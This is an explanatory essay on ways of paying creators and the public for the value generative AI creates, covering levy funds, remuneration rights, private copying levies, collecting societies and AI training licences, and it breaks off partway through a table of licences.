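# Levy Funds and Bilateral Licences as Ways of Sharing the Value AI Creates

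## What is being shared, and the forms a claim to it can take

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, music or computer code on request. Companies train it on very large collections of existing work, such as books, news articles, photographs and songs. Much of that work belongs to other people, many of whom want a share of the money. Proposals for paying them mostly follow one of two models. A levy is a compulsory charge that the law puts on a product, a service or a company's revenue. The proceeds go into a common fund, or pool, reserved for a named group, and a rule determines how they are divided. A bilateral deal is a contract that one AI company negotiates with one rights holder, such as a newspaper publisher, on terms that bind nobody else. Many existing arrangements fall between the two. The same choice arises on a larger scale in plans for sharing the gains from far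 more capable AI, where the claimants include people who created none of the training material.

### Four things people mean by "AI value"

"The value AI creates" can mean the benefit to users, company revenue, company profit or a windfall. These amounts differ so much that someone who switches between them in an argument can reach almost any conclusion.

Economists measure users' benefit as consumer surplus, which is the most a person would pay for something minus what they actually pay. Someone who would pay $30 a month for a chatbot but uses a free version has a monthly surplus of $30, none of which appears in any company's accounts. In *The economics of copyright and AI*, a study for the European Parliament, Peukert (2025) puts users' benefit at around ten times the AI industry's revenue. The underlying figures, for the United States in 2024, are a surplus of $97 billion and revenue of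 $7 billion, a ratio closer to fourteen to one. They come from the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson, who count only the American revenue of OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google in the passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025).

The surplus figure rests on surveys. In a March 2026 round, described in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked roughly 1,900 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a sum of money, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share of people who refuse at each amount gives a demand curve, and the area under the curve is the average valuation, $124.50 a month. Multiplying that by 115 million users and twelve months gives about $172 billion a year. Nguyen, a member of the same team, later updated the estimate to $183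 billion for July 2026 in *What is generative AI worth?*.

These estimates are uncertain. People may answer a hypothetical offer differently from a real one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also capped every valuation at $500, which lowers the estimate, since 12% of respondents refused even that amount. Half of users would give up the tools for about $11 a month or less, so the total depends heavily on a minority who value them very highly.

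Revenue, which is what customers pay the companies, has grown much faster than the surplus estimates. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. That is more than twice what the four companies earned in the United States in all of 2024. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic's total includes foreign and business customers, and the surveys leave out what employers gain. American users' surplus still looks roughly ten times as large as worldwide consumer sales, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues put at about $14.2 billion in 2025. With business sales included, the ratio of surplus to revenue has probably fallen a good deal since 2024.

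Profit is revenue minus costs, and the answer depends on which costs an accountant counts. Anthropic's third quarter gives four possible bases for a charge:

| Base | Amount | Yield of a 5% charge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $17 billion | $850 million |
| Adjusted operating profit (leaves out stock-based pay and a charitable charge) | about $2.6 billion | about $130 million |
| Operating result | loss of $567 million | nothing |
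| Net result | loss of $23.3 billion, mostly an accounting charge on convertible notes | nothing |

OpenAI had $6.7 billion of revenue and an operating loss of $12.3 billion in the second quarter, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time last quarter*.

A windfall is profit or wealth far beyond what it took to bring the investment about. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI firms promise in advance to donate part of any extreme profits. It defines these more narrowly, as profits a firm could not earn without fundamental, economically transformative breakthroughs in AI. Under its draft formula, a firm owes nothing until its annual profits pass 0.1% of gross world product, currently more than $100 billion, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is anywhere near that. A claim on the windfall would therefore pay nothing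 today, though it could one day be worth more than all the other claims.

A claim by authors to one per cent of the value AI creates would come to $970 million on the American figures for 2024 if value means users' benefit, and $70 million if it means revenue. Users' benefit is the hardest of these quantities to collect from, because people receive it as saved time and answered questions rather than cash, and a charge reaches it only when companies raise their prices. Ten per cent of users' benefit would have come to $9.7 billion, more than the four companies' entire American revenue from generative AI.

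### What a payment is for

A payment to someone outside the company can serve three purposes. It can compensate for harm, in which case the money goes to whoever suffered the loss and the size of the loss sets the amount. It can buy an input to the product, in which case the money goes to the supplier and the amount is one that both sides accept. It can also share a gain, in which case the recipients can be anyone with a stake in that gain. O'Keefe and colleagues, for example, want extreme profits from AI to reach everyone, not only the shareholders and executives of AI companies.

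Suppose a company trains a translation system on published novels. A freelance translator, none of whose work is in the training data, loses half of her commissions. Such a loss is realistic, since Peukert cites several studies in which demand and earnings for translation, writing and graphic design fell on freelance platforms. A novelist whose books are in the training data sells as many copies as before. A bus driver works in neither trade. The translator has a claim to compensation for harm, and the novelist has a claim to payment for the input. If the aim is to share the gain, the bus driver has as good a claim as the other two.

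Paying for the input can even increase the harm. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) presents a theoretical model of a platform that sells AI-generated content alongside human creators' work and shares its AI revenue with them. Sharing raises the price of the creators' own work, and more buyers switch to AI. The high-quality creator gains, because her share of the AI revenue exceeds the sales she loses. Buyers are worse off, and once AI serves the whole market they keep no surplus. That last result assumes the platform can charge buyers everything the AI content is worth to them, which competitors might prevent. The mechanism is still a reason to ask which of the purposes any scheme serves.

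### One novel, three legal forms

Suppose a developer copies a novel to train a model. What the novelist can demand depends on the form the law gives her claim.

An exclusive right lets its holder forbid a use, and so set a price for allowing it. If the right covers training, the developer has to ask the novelist for permission, and she can name a price or refuse. If she has signed her rights over to a publisher, the publisher decides. Copyright traditionally works this way, and *The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright* (Cooper, Martens and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a nearly exclusive right to control reproduction and reuse.

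Whether that control extends to training is unsettled. In 2025 two American judges held that training on books was fair use, a defence that permits some copying without permission. Judge Alsup still found that Anthropic had infringed copyright by downloading the books beforehand, and that claim led to a recovery of $1.5 billion, the largest copyright recovery in history. Judge Chhabria ruled for Meta but said he thought training on protected works was generally illegal and that these plaintiffs had argued their case badly. European Union law permits text and data mining, the automated analysis of large bodies of work, unless the rights holder opts out.

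A remuneration right is a right to be paid for a use that the holder cannot forbid. Under such a right, an AI developer can train on a novel without the author's permission but owes a fee, which a statute, a tribunal or a negotiation with an authors' organisation might set. A novelist who objects to the training receives only the fee.

With a tax, the developer pays the state on its profits or sales whether or not it copied the novel. The legislature decides how to spend the money, and the novelist has no more claim to it than any other member of the public. A levy for the benefit of authors falls between a tax and a remuneration right. It is compulsory and may be charged to companies that never used her book, but the law reserves the proceeds for a group that includes her.

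### Property rules and liability rules

Lawyers use the terms "property rule" and "liability rule" to distinguish a claim that includes a veto from one that only brings in money. In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, Calabresi and Melamed (1972) describe how the state decides who holds an entitlement, such as one to a piece of land or to silence when a neighbour likes noise, and how to protect it. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, anyone may take it by paying an amount that a public body sets, even if the holder would have asked for more. (Inalienability forbids the sale altogether.) An exclusive right over the novel is a property rule, and a remuneration right is a liability rule. Both can apply to the same novel. For example, a novelist might keep a veto over film adaptations but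 have only a right to payment for AI training.

Calabresi and Melamed use the example of a park to explain why a state might override the holder's price. A tract of land is divided among 1,000 owners, who each value their parcel at $8,000, or $8 million in total. The 100,000 citizens of the neighbouring town would each pay $100 for a park there, or $10 million in total, so a sale would create a gain of $2 million to divide. But the owners can guess this, and if enough of them hold out for more than $10,000, the total price will exceed $10 million and the town will get no park. The citizens can also prevent the sale by understating what the park is worth to them, hoping their neighbours will pay for it. The state can avoid both problems by setting the price of the parcels and taxing each citizen for the benefit.

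In the paper's example, an owner named Taney says his parcel is worth $12,000 to him, though neighbours sold identical ones for $10,000. He may be bluffing, or he may love the place. The state cannot tell which, so it pays an "objective" value that is sometimes too low, and the owner bears the loss.

The novelist under a remuneration right is in Taney's position. The developer is less like the town, which needs every parcel for its park, because a training set can do without any one novel. Peukert also reports that more data of the same kind brings diminishing returns, so a lone novelist gains little by holding out. Buying permission book by book is hard mostly because of the work of finding the owners and dealing with them. Peukert cites an estimate that about 13% of the books still in copyright in the EU are orphan works, whose owners cannot be identified or located. He also cites a study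 of LAION, a very large public collection of images, in which about 0.07% of rights holders had opted in to AI training and about 2% had opted out. Nobody was paying them to opt in, and real fees might have drawn more. Still, most rights holders did nothing, so the outcome depends mostly on the rule that applies to those who do nothing.

A liability rule also lets the state favour one group over another. Calabresi and Melamed note that public bodies tend to do this when they set the value, as they had in American compensation for accidents and for land taken by the government. A tribunal that fixes a training fee can likewise set it to favour authors or developers.

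### Four questions to ask of any arrangement

The first question about a levy, a licence or a deal is who must pay. For the novel, it could be the developer that trained the model, a company that builds a product on it, or the seller of a device. The company legally required to pay may not bear the cost, because it can raise its prices. The share of the charge passed on to customers this way is called the pass-through. Peukert concludes that users would bear most of the cost of copyright royalties on AI.

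The next question is what base and rate to use. The base is the quantity on which the payer calculates the charge, such as revenue, profit or the number of devices sold, and the rate is the percentage or amount applied to it. Anthropic's quarter shows that a rate means little without a stated base. Some bilateral deals need neither, since the parties can agree on a lump sum.

A bilateral licence pays whoever signed it. For a novel, that is often the publisher, and the novelist's share depends on a separate contract. Peukert notes that publishers and other intermediaries capture a large share of copyright income. A levy fund needs a rule for dividing its money, which might be based on the number of works, on sales, or on attribution, an estimate of how much each work contributed to the model.

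The last question is who can refuse or leave. A party's fallback is what it gets if there is no deal, and a better fallback gives it a stronger bargaining position. A novelist with an exclusive right can withhold the book and look for another buyer. With a remuneration right, her fallback is the official fee, and developers have little reason to offer more. A developer's fallbacks include leaving the novel out of its training data, training in a country with looser rules, or withdrawing its product from a country that insists on payment. The less a withdrawal would cost the company, the more seriously that country has to take the threat.

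## Private copying levies

Private copying levies are the longest-running large scheme that pays creators for uses they cannot forbid. They began in West Germany, where tape recorders let people copy music at home. In 1955 the Federal Court of Justice held that home taping needed the rights holders' permission, but GEMA, the German society of composers and music publishers, had no practical way to enforce the ruling. GEMA asked the courts to make dealers record every buyer's identity. In 1964 the Federal Court refused, because checking up on buyers would have violated the privacy of the home. Parliament then passed the Copyright Act of 1965, which allowed people to copy for private use and in return required the makers of recorders to pay creators up to 5% of each recorder's selling price.

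The *Private Copying Global Study 2026* (CISAC, 2026) counts private copying levy schemes in 51 countries, 31 of them in Europe. They raised €1.06 billion in 2024, the vast majority of it in Europe, according to BIEM (2026), a federation of music rights societies that helped to prepare the study. BIEM and CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, both represent the people who receive the money. Income has been flat in cash terms since 2017, so inflation has reduced its real value to about the level of 2007–2010.

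### One French smartphone

France introduced its levy in 1985, for audio and video cassettes. Its law gives authors, performers and producers an exclusive right over copying, makes an exception for private copies, and grants them a flat-rate payment in return. Anyone who makes or imports phones, tablets or memory cards owes a fixed sum on each one they put on the French market. They can add it to the price, so the customer usually bears it. Copie France, the society that collects the levy, sends each company a single invoice and passes the money every month to the societies that represent the recipients.

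The French levy on a new smartphone with more than 64 gigabytes of storage is €14 before VAT, according to Copie France's *Barèmes de rémunération pour copie privée applicables au 1er janvier 2026* (2026). Total collections are about €250 million a year, and smartphones supply about 75% of them, a Copie France representative said in Commission copie privée's *Compte rendu de la séance du 11 décembre 2025* (2025), the minutes of the body that sets the rates. That is roughly €187 million from smartphones, or 13.4 million phones at €14 each. The real number of phones must be somewhat higher, because refurbished phones and those with less storage carry a lower levy.

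A quarter of the money goes to cultural projects, which takes €3.50 out of the €14. French law fixes how the remaining €10.50 divides between groups, and the split depends on what people copy:

| If the phone held only | Authors | Performers | Producers or publishers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Music | €5.25 | €2.63 | €2.63 |
| Films and television | €3.50 | €3.50 | €3.50 |
| Text or images | €5.25 | nothing | €5.25 |

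A real phone holds a mixture of content, and the societies also deduct their running costs. Some shares are very small. French press publishers together received €2.04 million in 2025, according to CFC's *Copie privée numérique de la presse* (2025), which is less than 1% of the national total.

The commission calculates the €14 from surveys. A polling firm asks people what they copy and onto which devices. The commission excludes illegal copies and those that need a licence, then gives each remaining type of copy a value in euros to get an amount per gigabyte. It then sets a charge for each size of device. Twelve of its members represent rights holders, six represent manufacturers and importers, and six represent consumers, with a state official in the chair. If the members fail to agree, no other authority, including the government, can set the rates.

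The twelve-to-twelve split favours rights holders because they share one interest, while consumers and manufacturers have different ones. A single absence on the other side can also give rights holders a majority. AFNUM (2023), a French manufacturers' association, complained that rights holders alone controlled which proposals passed. The Netherlands also divides the seats equally between payers and recipients. According to SONT, the Dutch rate-setting body, the independent chair decided the rates for 2023 when the two sides could not agree.

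### The harm test

Article 5(2)(b) of Directive 2001/29, the EU's main copyright directive, allows member states to permit copies that a natural person makes for private, non-commercial use. States that do so must arrange "fair compensation" for rights holders. This compensation covers only lawful copying, not piracy. In *A statutory compensation model for AI training*, Madera (2025) counts levy systems in 25 of the 27 member states and proposes a similar charge on AI developers.

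The directive does not define fair compensation, which left the task to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. In *Padawan* (2010), a Spanish dispute about blank discs and music players, the Court ruled that the payment must be based on the harm that private copying causes. A state therefore cannot impose the levy on equipment that plainly serves only professional purposes. In *Amazon v Austro-Mechana* (2013), the Court let states collect the levy on every sale and refund the buyers who should not have paid, provided that practical difficulties justify this and the refund works in practice.

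The question in *Reprobel* (2015) was who suffers the harm. Belgium gave half of the compensation to publishers, and the Court objected because the directive does not list publishers among the holders of the reproduction right and nothing obliged them to let authors benefit. Spain had meanwhile abolished its levy and paid rights holders from the state budget. The Court rejected this in *EGEDA* (2016) because companies' taxes would have helped fund compensation for copies that only private individuals may make. *The case for copyright levies reform* (2024), by the device makers' association DigitalEurope, points out that Finland still pays from its state budget. *EGEDA* allows a state to use public money if it makes sure that private copiers bear the cost. In *Austro-Mechana v Strato* (2022), the Court held that private copies in cloud storage count as well, although a state need not charge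 the cloud company if it compensates rights holders in another way.

France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, equates the harm from private copying with the income a rights holder could have obtained if it were possible to authorise each copy individually. Rights holders do not have to show that they lost sales, and they have a claim even if they lost none. They get nothing extra for sales lost to streaming or changing taste. Although the levy is called compensation for harm, it is calculated more like the price of an input, estimated for a sale that never took place.

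### When the technology moves on

The levy applies to a list of products, which becomes outdated as technology changes. The United States passed its Audio Home Recording Act in 1992, when the music industry feared digital audio tape. Makers and importers must pay 2% of the wholesale price of digital audio recorders and 3% of the wholesale price of blank digital media. The Act's definition of a recorder excludes general-purpose computers, and in 1999 an appeals court held that it also excluded an early MP3 player. Americans moved their music to devices the Act did not cover. The Act is still in force, but Congress has never widened it, and CISAC describes it as a narrow scheme based on dated legislation.

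Canada charges a levy on blank audio media, which for years meant recordable CDs. Its Copyright Board tried to extend the levy to the memory inside digital music players, but in 2004 the Federal Court of Appeal ruled that the law did not allow it. Income fell from about C$38 million in 2004 to under C$3 million in 2016, according to the society that collects it, because Canadians stopped buying blank CDs even though they kept copying. Japan's income has fallen sharply for the same reason, and CISAC estimates that a levy on smartphones, computers and tablets there could raise up to €212.7 million a year.

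French law is more flexible because it leaves the list of products to the commission, which can add new devices without going back to parliament. The tariff still includes cassettes and floppy disks, at 1.5 cents per disk, but most of the roughly twenty product families on it are no longer sold in shops, and smartphones have replaced them. The commission has also extended the levy beyond physical products, so television companies that record programmes for subscribers on remote servers pay between €0.21 and €0.75 per user each month. Even so, collections have fallen from a peak of nearly €300 million about ten years ago.

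Cloud storage is harder to levy because the customer buys no device. Two methods have emerged since *Strato*. Austria charges the service. Its Supreme Court decided in December 2025 that companies offering cloud storage to Austrian customers owe the levy even if their data centres are abroad, and a tariff has applied since April 2026, as the law firm DORDA explains in *Storage Media Levy*. The Netherlands instead raises the rates on phones, tablets and computers to account for their owners' cloud storage. The Dutch method is easier to enforce because phone sellers are easier to find than foreign storage companies, but it also charges people who store nothing in the cloud.

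### Buyers who do not copy

A person who buys a phone and never copies a song pays the same €14 levy as someone who copies thousands. The Court of Justice accepted this in *Padawan*. It held that a state may presume private buyers use all the functions of a device, and that the device's ability to copy is enough to justify the charge.

The main reply to the charge of rough justice is that measuring each person's copying would be worse. A report by the Commission copie privée describes tracking what each citizen does with a phone as both materially impossible and undesirable. The German court raised essentially the same objection in 1964. The amounts are also small. CISAC estimates €3.19 per person a year in a household with many devices and €1.14 for an elderly couple with few. France's total is a little under €4 per inhabitant. For sums this small, an occasional overcharge seems acceptable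 if it avoids monitoring people.

The flat rate is less defensible in that it depends on storage capacity and ignores price. A representative of French refurbishers told the commission that the buyer of a €250 refurbished phone pays €10.08 including VAT, or 4% of the price. On a new €1,000 phone, the levy is €16.80 including VAT, or 1.7%. The commission's chair defends the principle on the ground that the payment reflects copying, not the selling price. This is consistent with the harm test but does not reduce the burden on people who buy cheap phones.

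EU law allows no compensation for copies outside private use, but it is hard to tell business buyers from private ones at the point of sale. Both sides of the commission want to add computers to the list, and about 40 to 50% of the computers sold in France go to professional users. The question reached the Court of Justice through a German dispute, in which the computer company Bluechip objected to paying levies on computers it had sold between 2014 and 2017. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that German law presumes private copying unless the seller can prove otherwise.

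In January 2026 the Court allowed states to charge manufacturers and importers even for sales to professionals, so long as effective exemptions and refunds exist (ECIJA, *The CJEU supports compensation for private copying on sales to professionals*, 2026). The French commission discussed the ruling in February 2026 and took it to mean that the use of the device matters, not who bought it. It also understood that a signed statement from a business can be enough if a national body verifies such statements (Commission copie privée, 2026).

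Refunds work less well than this suggests. Handling requests now occupies a large part of Copie France's staff, and a French consumer protection official reported that some professionals cannot claim because the seller never sent them an invoice. For computers, the rights holders would prefer to exempt the professional market from the start by identifying the distributors that supply it. That is probably the better design wherever a large share of buyers should not be paying, because when few of them claim refunds, offices end up paying a levy meant to compensate for private copying.

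### Streaming and the size of the harm

If most people now stream their music and films, they have less reason to copy them. Poland Insight reported in January 2026 that the Digital Poland Association objects to levies on smartphones and televisions that people mainly use to access legal content. In April 2026, a representative of the rights holders on the French commission confirmed that streaming has reduced private copying of music and video, though not of text and still images.

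Streaming services let subscribers save songs and episodes for offline use, and Dutch collecting societies wanted those files to count as private copies. On 16 April 2026, in *Stichting de Thuiskopie*, the Court of Justice ruled that they do not. The user never controls the file. The service makes it, encrypts it and keeps it inside the app, and it can disappear when the subscription ends. According to Golunova (2026), in *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the private copying exception*, the Court reasoned mainly that offering such a file makes the work available to the public, while the private copying exception covers only reproduction.

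According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Streaming Without Copying* (2026), the Court also saw no harm to compensate where the rights holder keeps technical control and authorises the copy through a licence, whose fee may depend on how often people play it. A levy suits uses that the rights holder cannot control. Where encryption restores that control, the rights holder can sell permission, and a levy would pay them a second time for the same use. *Streaming Without Copying* questions whether recordings on set-top boxes, which providers typically encrypt and control, still qualify for a levy. If they do not, the French charge on remote television recording is also open to challenge.

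In the Netherlands, SONT had already cut the charge on a smartphone from €7.30 to €5.30 for 2023, after an appeal court excluded streaming downloads in 2022. In France, the dispute is now over how to value each remaining copy. Manufacturers want the value to reflect streaming income, because someone who wants a film chooses between renting and buying. Rights holders answer that a copy is something a person keeps, and that nobody prices a second home by averaging house prices with rents.

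Commission copie privée's *Compte rendu de la séance du 15 avril 2026* (2026) records a proposal by rights holders that would raise the charge on new smartphones above 64 gigabytes by about 29% to 71% and add about €29 to a new laptop. Much of the increase comes from counting the cloud, which raises the result by 40%. A manufacturers' representative estimated the extra cost at nearly €150 million a year, on top of a present total of about €250 million. The rights holders reply that the new rates would stay below 3% of the retail price for most phones.

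National rates show how much room the method leaves:

| Device | France, 2026 | Netherlands, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New smartphone above 64 GB | €14.00 | €5.70 |
| New tablet above 64 GB | €14.00 | €2.80 |
| Laptop | nothing yet | €2.80 |
| Refurbished smartphone above 64 GB | €8.40 | €3.42, or nothing if the phone has already paid |

French tablet owners surely do not copy five times as much as Dutch ones. Government inspectors criticised the French surveys in 2022, and the commission has since enlarged its samples. This will make the count of copies more reliable, but no survey can establish what a copy would have cost in a market that does not exist. The harm test rules out some ways of charging, but within those limits the rate is negotiated. Germany's collections fell from €307 million in 2020 to €221 million in 2021 after a renegotiation, according to a report for the French Ministère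 de la Culture. The harm is unlikely to have fallen by more than a quarter in one year.

### Paying twice

The sharpest complaint is about refurbished phones. The first buyer paid the levy when the phone was new, and France charges it again, at 60% of the rate for new phones, when a refurbisher resells it. Refurbishers say their average margin is under €10 per phone. Germany exempts phones that a dealer buys and resells within the country. In September 2025 the appeal court in The Hague ruled that Dutch collectors cannot charge the levy on a refurbished device if it has already been paid in the Netherlands (SONT, 2025).

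The French rights holders reply that the second owner makes copies of their own, and that they ask for 40% less on refurbished phones because people use them for a shorter time. This answers the objection only if the first payment covered only the first owner's copying, since a tariff meant to cover the whole life of a phone would leave nothing to charge the second time. The rights holders' figures appear to count two years of copying on a new device, which supports their reply.

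Similar reasoning applies to another of the Polish association's complaints, that a customer who buys a phone and a memory card pays a levy on both. Two charges are fair if they cover different copies. The French rights holders apply that rule to cloud storage by excluding files that came from another device, because the levy has already covered the first copy. Whether a tariff avoids double counting depends on the details of a survey that few buyers will ever see. A French official said that most consumers do not know the levy exists.

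### The cultural quarter

More than 20 countries reserve part of the levy income for social or cultural purposes, such as festivals, training and artists' pensions. France reserves a quarter, or about €62 million a year. Music festivals there receive an amount from this share comparable to their combined subsidies from the culture ministry's regional offices and the national music centre, according to the ministry's report.

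The commission's chair insists that the levy is not a tax but private remuneration for copying. However, if a songwriter's share of the harm is €100, she receives €75, and the remaining €25 may support a festival that never books her. Manufacturers can also object that they are financing cultural policy outside the state budget, with no annual vote on how much to spend.

In *Amazon v Austro-Mechana*, the Court of Justice accepted an Austrian law that sent half of the levy money to social and cultural institutions, on condition that those institutions actually benefit the people entitled to compensation and do not discriminate between them. A pension fund for musicians meets that condition more easily than a festival does. The arrangement also has a practical defence: many individual payments would be too small to matter, while the pooled money can pay for a training course or a season of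 concerts. That is a good argument for spending public money on culture, but a weak answer to the songwriter whose €25 went to a purpose she did not choose.

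## Collecting societies and collective licences

Copie France collects a charge imposed by law, but most collecting societies mainly sell permission to use works. A collecting society is an organisation that licenses the rights of many holders together, collects the fees and pays them out. In the basic form, songwriters choose whether to join and radio stations choose whether to buy a licence. A station that refuses must stop playing the members' songs or risk a lawsuit, because the members hold exclusive rights. A levy pays for copying that nobody can forbid, and a society's only role may be to collect and distribute the money. The same society often handles both licences and levies. GEMA, whose lawsuits over home taping led to the first levy, earns most of its income from licences to broadcasters, streaming services and venues.

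The model for collective licensing comes from nineteenth-century music. In 1847 the composer Ernest Bourget heard the orchestra of a Paris café playing his work, refused to pay for his drinks and won the resulting lawsuit. No composer could monitor every café alone, so in 1851 French composers and publishers founded SACEM to track performances and collect fees on their behalf.

### The blanket licence

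Most societies sell a blanket licence, which covers everything in the catalogue for one fee. A radio station with a blanket licence can play any of the members' songs at any time without asking. The fee is usually a flat sum or a percentage of revenue, so playing one more song costs nothing extra.

The American television network CBS challenged this design in court. It wanted to pay for each song it used, but the two big American societies, ASCAP and BMI, offered a fee for the whole catalogue. CBS argued that thousands of competing songwriters who sell at a single price are fixing prices, which American antitrust law normally forbids outright. The Supreme Court disagreed in *BMI v CBS* (1979) and required judges to weigh the licence's benefits against its harm to competition. Justice White wrote that with a blanket licence "the whole is truly greater than the sum of its parts", because the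 buyer also gets immediate access and protection from lawsuits, which no single songwriter could sell. In 1980 an appeals court weighed the two and upheld the licence, mainly because CBS had not shown that it could not deal with songwriters directly.

That reasoning depends on members being free to license their work outside the society. ASCAP and BMI hold only non-exclusive rights, so a songwriter can still license a network herself. But a network that has already paid for the whole catalogue saves nothing by also paying her, so direct deals are rare even where they are allowed.

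### What pooling saves and what it costs

The economic case for a collecting society starts with the cost of negotiating a licence with each owner. Suppose a bar plays 3,000 songs a month and would pay $100 for them, or about three cents a song. Finding one owner and agreeing a price costs far more than three cents, so without a society the bar either stops the music or plays it illegally. In *Collective Management*, Gervais and Finlay (2026) likewise describe users abandoning legitimate uses or going ahead without paying.

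Pooling removes most of that cost. If 10,000 bars each dealt directly with 20,000 songwriters, they would need 200 million contracts, but with a collecting society as intermediary, 30,000 are enough. The saving is largest when many small users each use many works, and it shrinks when one large buyer wants one valuable work. Gervais and Finlay therefore recommend direct contracts for deals such as a film option or a television theme song.

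The drawback is that the society becomes the only seller. If the works can replace each other, this ends competition between their owners. But if a buyer needs all of them, as the town in Calabresi and Melamed's example needs every parcel for its park, separate owners can each hold out for too much, and a single seller may charge less than they would in total.

Training data has features of both cases. A developer can replace one novel with another, which suggests that a society of novelists would raise prices. But a developer that wants protection from lawsuits needs a licence from everyone who might sue. A collective licence for AI training is therefore easiest to justify when it covers nearly all the owners of a given kind of work.

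*An Economic Analysis of Copyright Collectives* (1992), by Stanley Besen, Sheila Kirby and Steven Salop, describes another problem. It treats a society as a cooperative that shares its income among its members. Suppose ten songwriters share $1,000 equally, and an eleventh would raise the total to $1,060. Admitting her would cut each share from $100 to about $96, so the ten have a reason to keep her out even though users value her songs. If the law makes them admit her, she receives about $96 for adding $60, which gives songwriters a reason to join even when their work is worth less than it costs to make. A society therefore tends to be too small if it can refuse members and too large if it cannot. Paying members according to how much their songs are used reduces the problem but does not remove it, because a new song can get most of its plays by displacing old ones.

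### Who sets the price

Because a society can have a near-monopoly, many countries let an outside body settle disputes about its fees. ASCAP and BMI operate under consent decrees, which are court-supervised settlements of antitrust cases that the US government brought in 1941. They must offer a licence to anyone who asks, on similar terms to similar users. If ASCAP and a user cannot agree on a fee, either can go to a federal court in New York, known in this role as the rate court, where ASCAP must prove that its proposed fee is reasonable. BMI has had a rate court since 1994.

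Judges can arrive at different rates when deciding what is "reasonable". Pandora, an internet radio service, took both societies to court. In 2014 one judge set its ASCAP fee at 1.85% of revenue through 2015, although ASCAP had asked for a rate rising to 3%. In 2015 another judge of the same court gave BMI the 2.5% it wanted. Both judges based their decisions on deals that publishers had made elsewhere, but they disagreed about which deals were good evidence.

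The Copyright Royalty Board, a panel of three judges appointed by the Librarian of Congress, sets the rates for American licences that copyright owners cannot refuse to grant, including the one that covers the reproduction of songs by streaming services. By law, the Board must estimate the price a willing buyer and a willing seller would have agreed on, so, like the French commission on private copying, it has to price a sale that does not take place. Often the parties settle and the Board adopts their figure, as it did for the streaming rates from 2023 to 2027.

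A songwriter who joins a collecting society still holds an exclusive right in law, but if the society must license anyone who asks at a price a court can set, she has in practice exchanged her veto for a claim to payment. Robert Merges described this in *Contracting into Liability Rules* (1996). He preferred such arrangements to compulsory licences because the owners build the institution themselves, know their industry and can change the rules without waiting for a legislature. A member can also withdraw her rights, although this is of little use if she has no other way to reach users.

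### From a stream to a payment

Dividing the money requires a record of what people used, and streaming services have an almost complete one. Suppose a service earns $100 million in a month. Leaving aside minimum payments, the 2026 rate for songwriters and publishers is 15.3% of revenue, or $15.3 million. The service subtracts what it pays ASCAP, BMI and similar bodies for public performance, say $6 million, which leaves $9.3 million. If subscribers played five billion streams, each is worth 0.186 cents, and a song with a million streams earns $1,860.

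Bars keep no record of the music they play, so societies estimate it from samples or sources such as radio logs. A bar that plays only local jazz may therefore be paying mostly for pop hits. These estimates are cheap to make but tend to overcount well-known music.

Even with perfect counts, royalties can't be paid correctly if nobody knows who owns the song. Suppose two people wrote the song with a million streams, and one never registered her half. Nobody knows where to send her $930. Until 2021, American streaming services held such money themselves. The Music Modernization Act of 2018 created the Mechanical Licensing Collective to run a blanket licence for streaming and build a public database of owners. The Act also protected services from certain lawsuits over past use if they handed over their unmatched royalties.

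In February 2021 the collective announced that 20 services had transferred about $424 million, roughly three quarters of it from Apple and Spotify. The collective has since paid out part of this money as it matched songs to owners, but the work was slow, partly because the Copyright Royalty Board did not settle the rates for 2018 to 2022 until 2023. Under the Act, the collective is to divide money that stays unclaimed after a holding period of about three years among the owners it has already identified, in proportion to their market share. The law did not allow this before January 2023, and after that date the collective continued matching instead.

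Under the market-share rule, an unregistered writer's royalties would go largely to the biggest publishers. Publishers also hold ten of the fourteen voting seats on the collective's board, so those who would gain if money goes unclaimed oversee the search for its owners. European Union rules let societies treat money as undistributable after three years, but a society's general assembly of members then decides how to use it, and national law can direct it to social or cultural purposes.

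The American case covers one kind of work in one country, and it has a compulsory licence and a purpose-built database. A society that licensed ordinary web pages would have far worse information about who owns them.

### Licensing for people who never joined

A voluntary society can license only its members' rights, so a user who wants to cover every work still risks infringement claims from non-members. Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden addressed this with extended collective licences in the early 1960s, when broadcasters wanted one agreement that would cover all music and literature. Under such a licence, a society that represents a substantial number of the owners of a type of work negotiates the terms, and the law extends them to owners who never joined. Those owners have a right to payment and usually a right to opt out.

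Norway's National Library uses such a licence to put twentieth-century Norwegian books online for readers in Norway without having to trace every author's heirs. It pays an annual fee per page to Kopinor, the society for authors and publishers, and an author can have a book taken down.

An opt-out protects non-members only if they hear about it. In *Soulier and Doke* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected a French scheme for out-of-print books because nothing ensured that each author was actually informed. The EU's 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market lets member states use extended licences, but only in areas where asking each owner for permission would be impractical. The society must be representative and treat non-members as it treats members, the state must publicise the licence, and owners must be able to opt out easily at any time.

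The United States once came close to this model. A class action settlement between Google and the Authors Guild over Google's scanning of library books would have let Google sell access to out-of-print books unless their copyright owners objected. Judge Chin rejected it in 2011 and suggested that an opt-in version would remove many of the objections. That version would have left out most of the forgotten books, which were the main reason for the settlement.

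### The AI licences on sale

Societies have started to sell licences for AI, a term that covers very different uses. *IPG Autumn Conference 2026*, a report by Publishers' Licensing Services, which represents British publishers in collective licensing, distinguishes three. A worker can paste a licensed article into a chatbot to get a summary. A product can look up licensed material while it answers a question, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. A developer can train or fine-tune a model on the material.

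| Licence | Use it covers | Position by late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copyright Clearance Center, United States | Companies' internal use of works in AI systems | On sale within its annual business licence |
| Copyright Agency, Australia | Staff prompts, and sharing the results with colleagues | On sale within its annual business licence |
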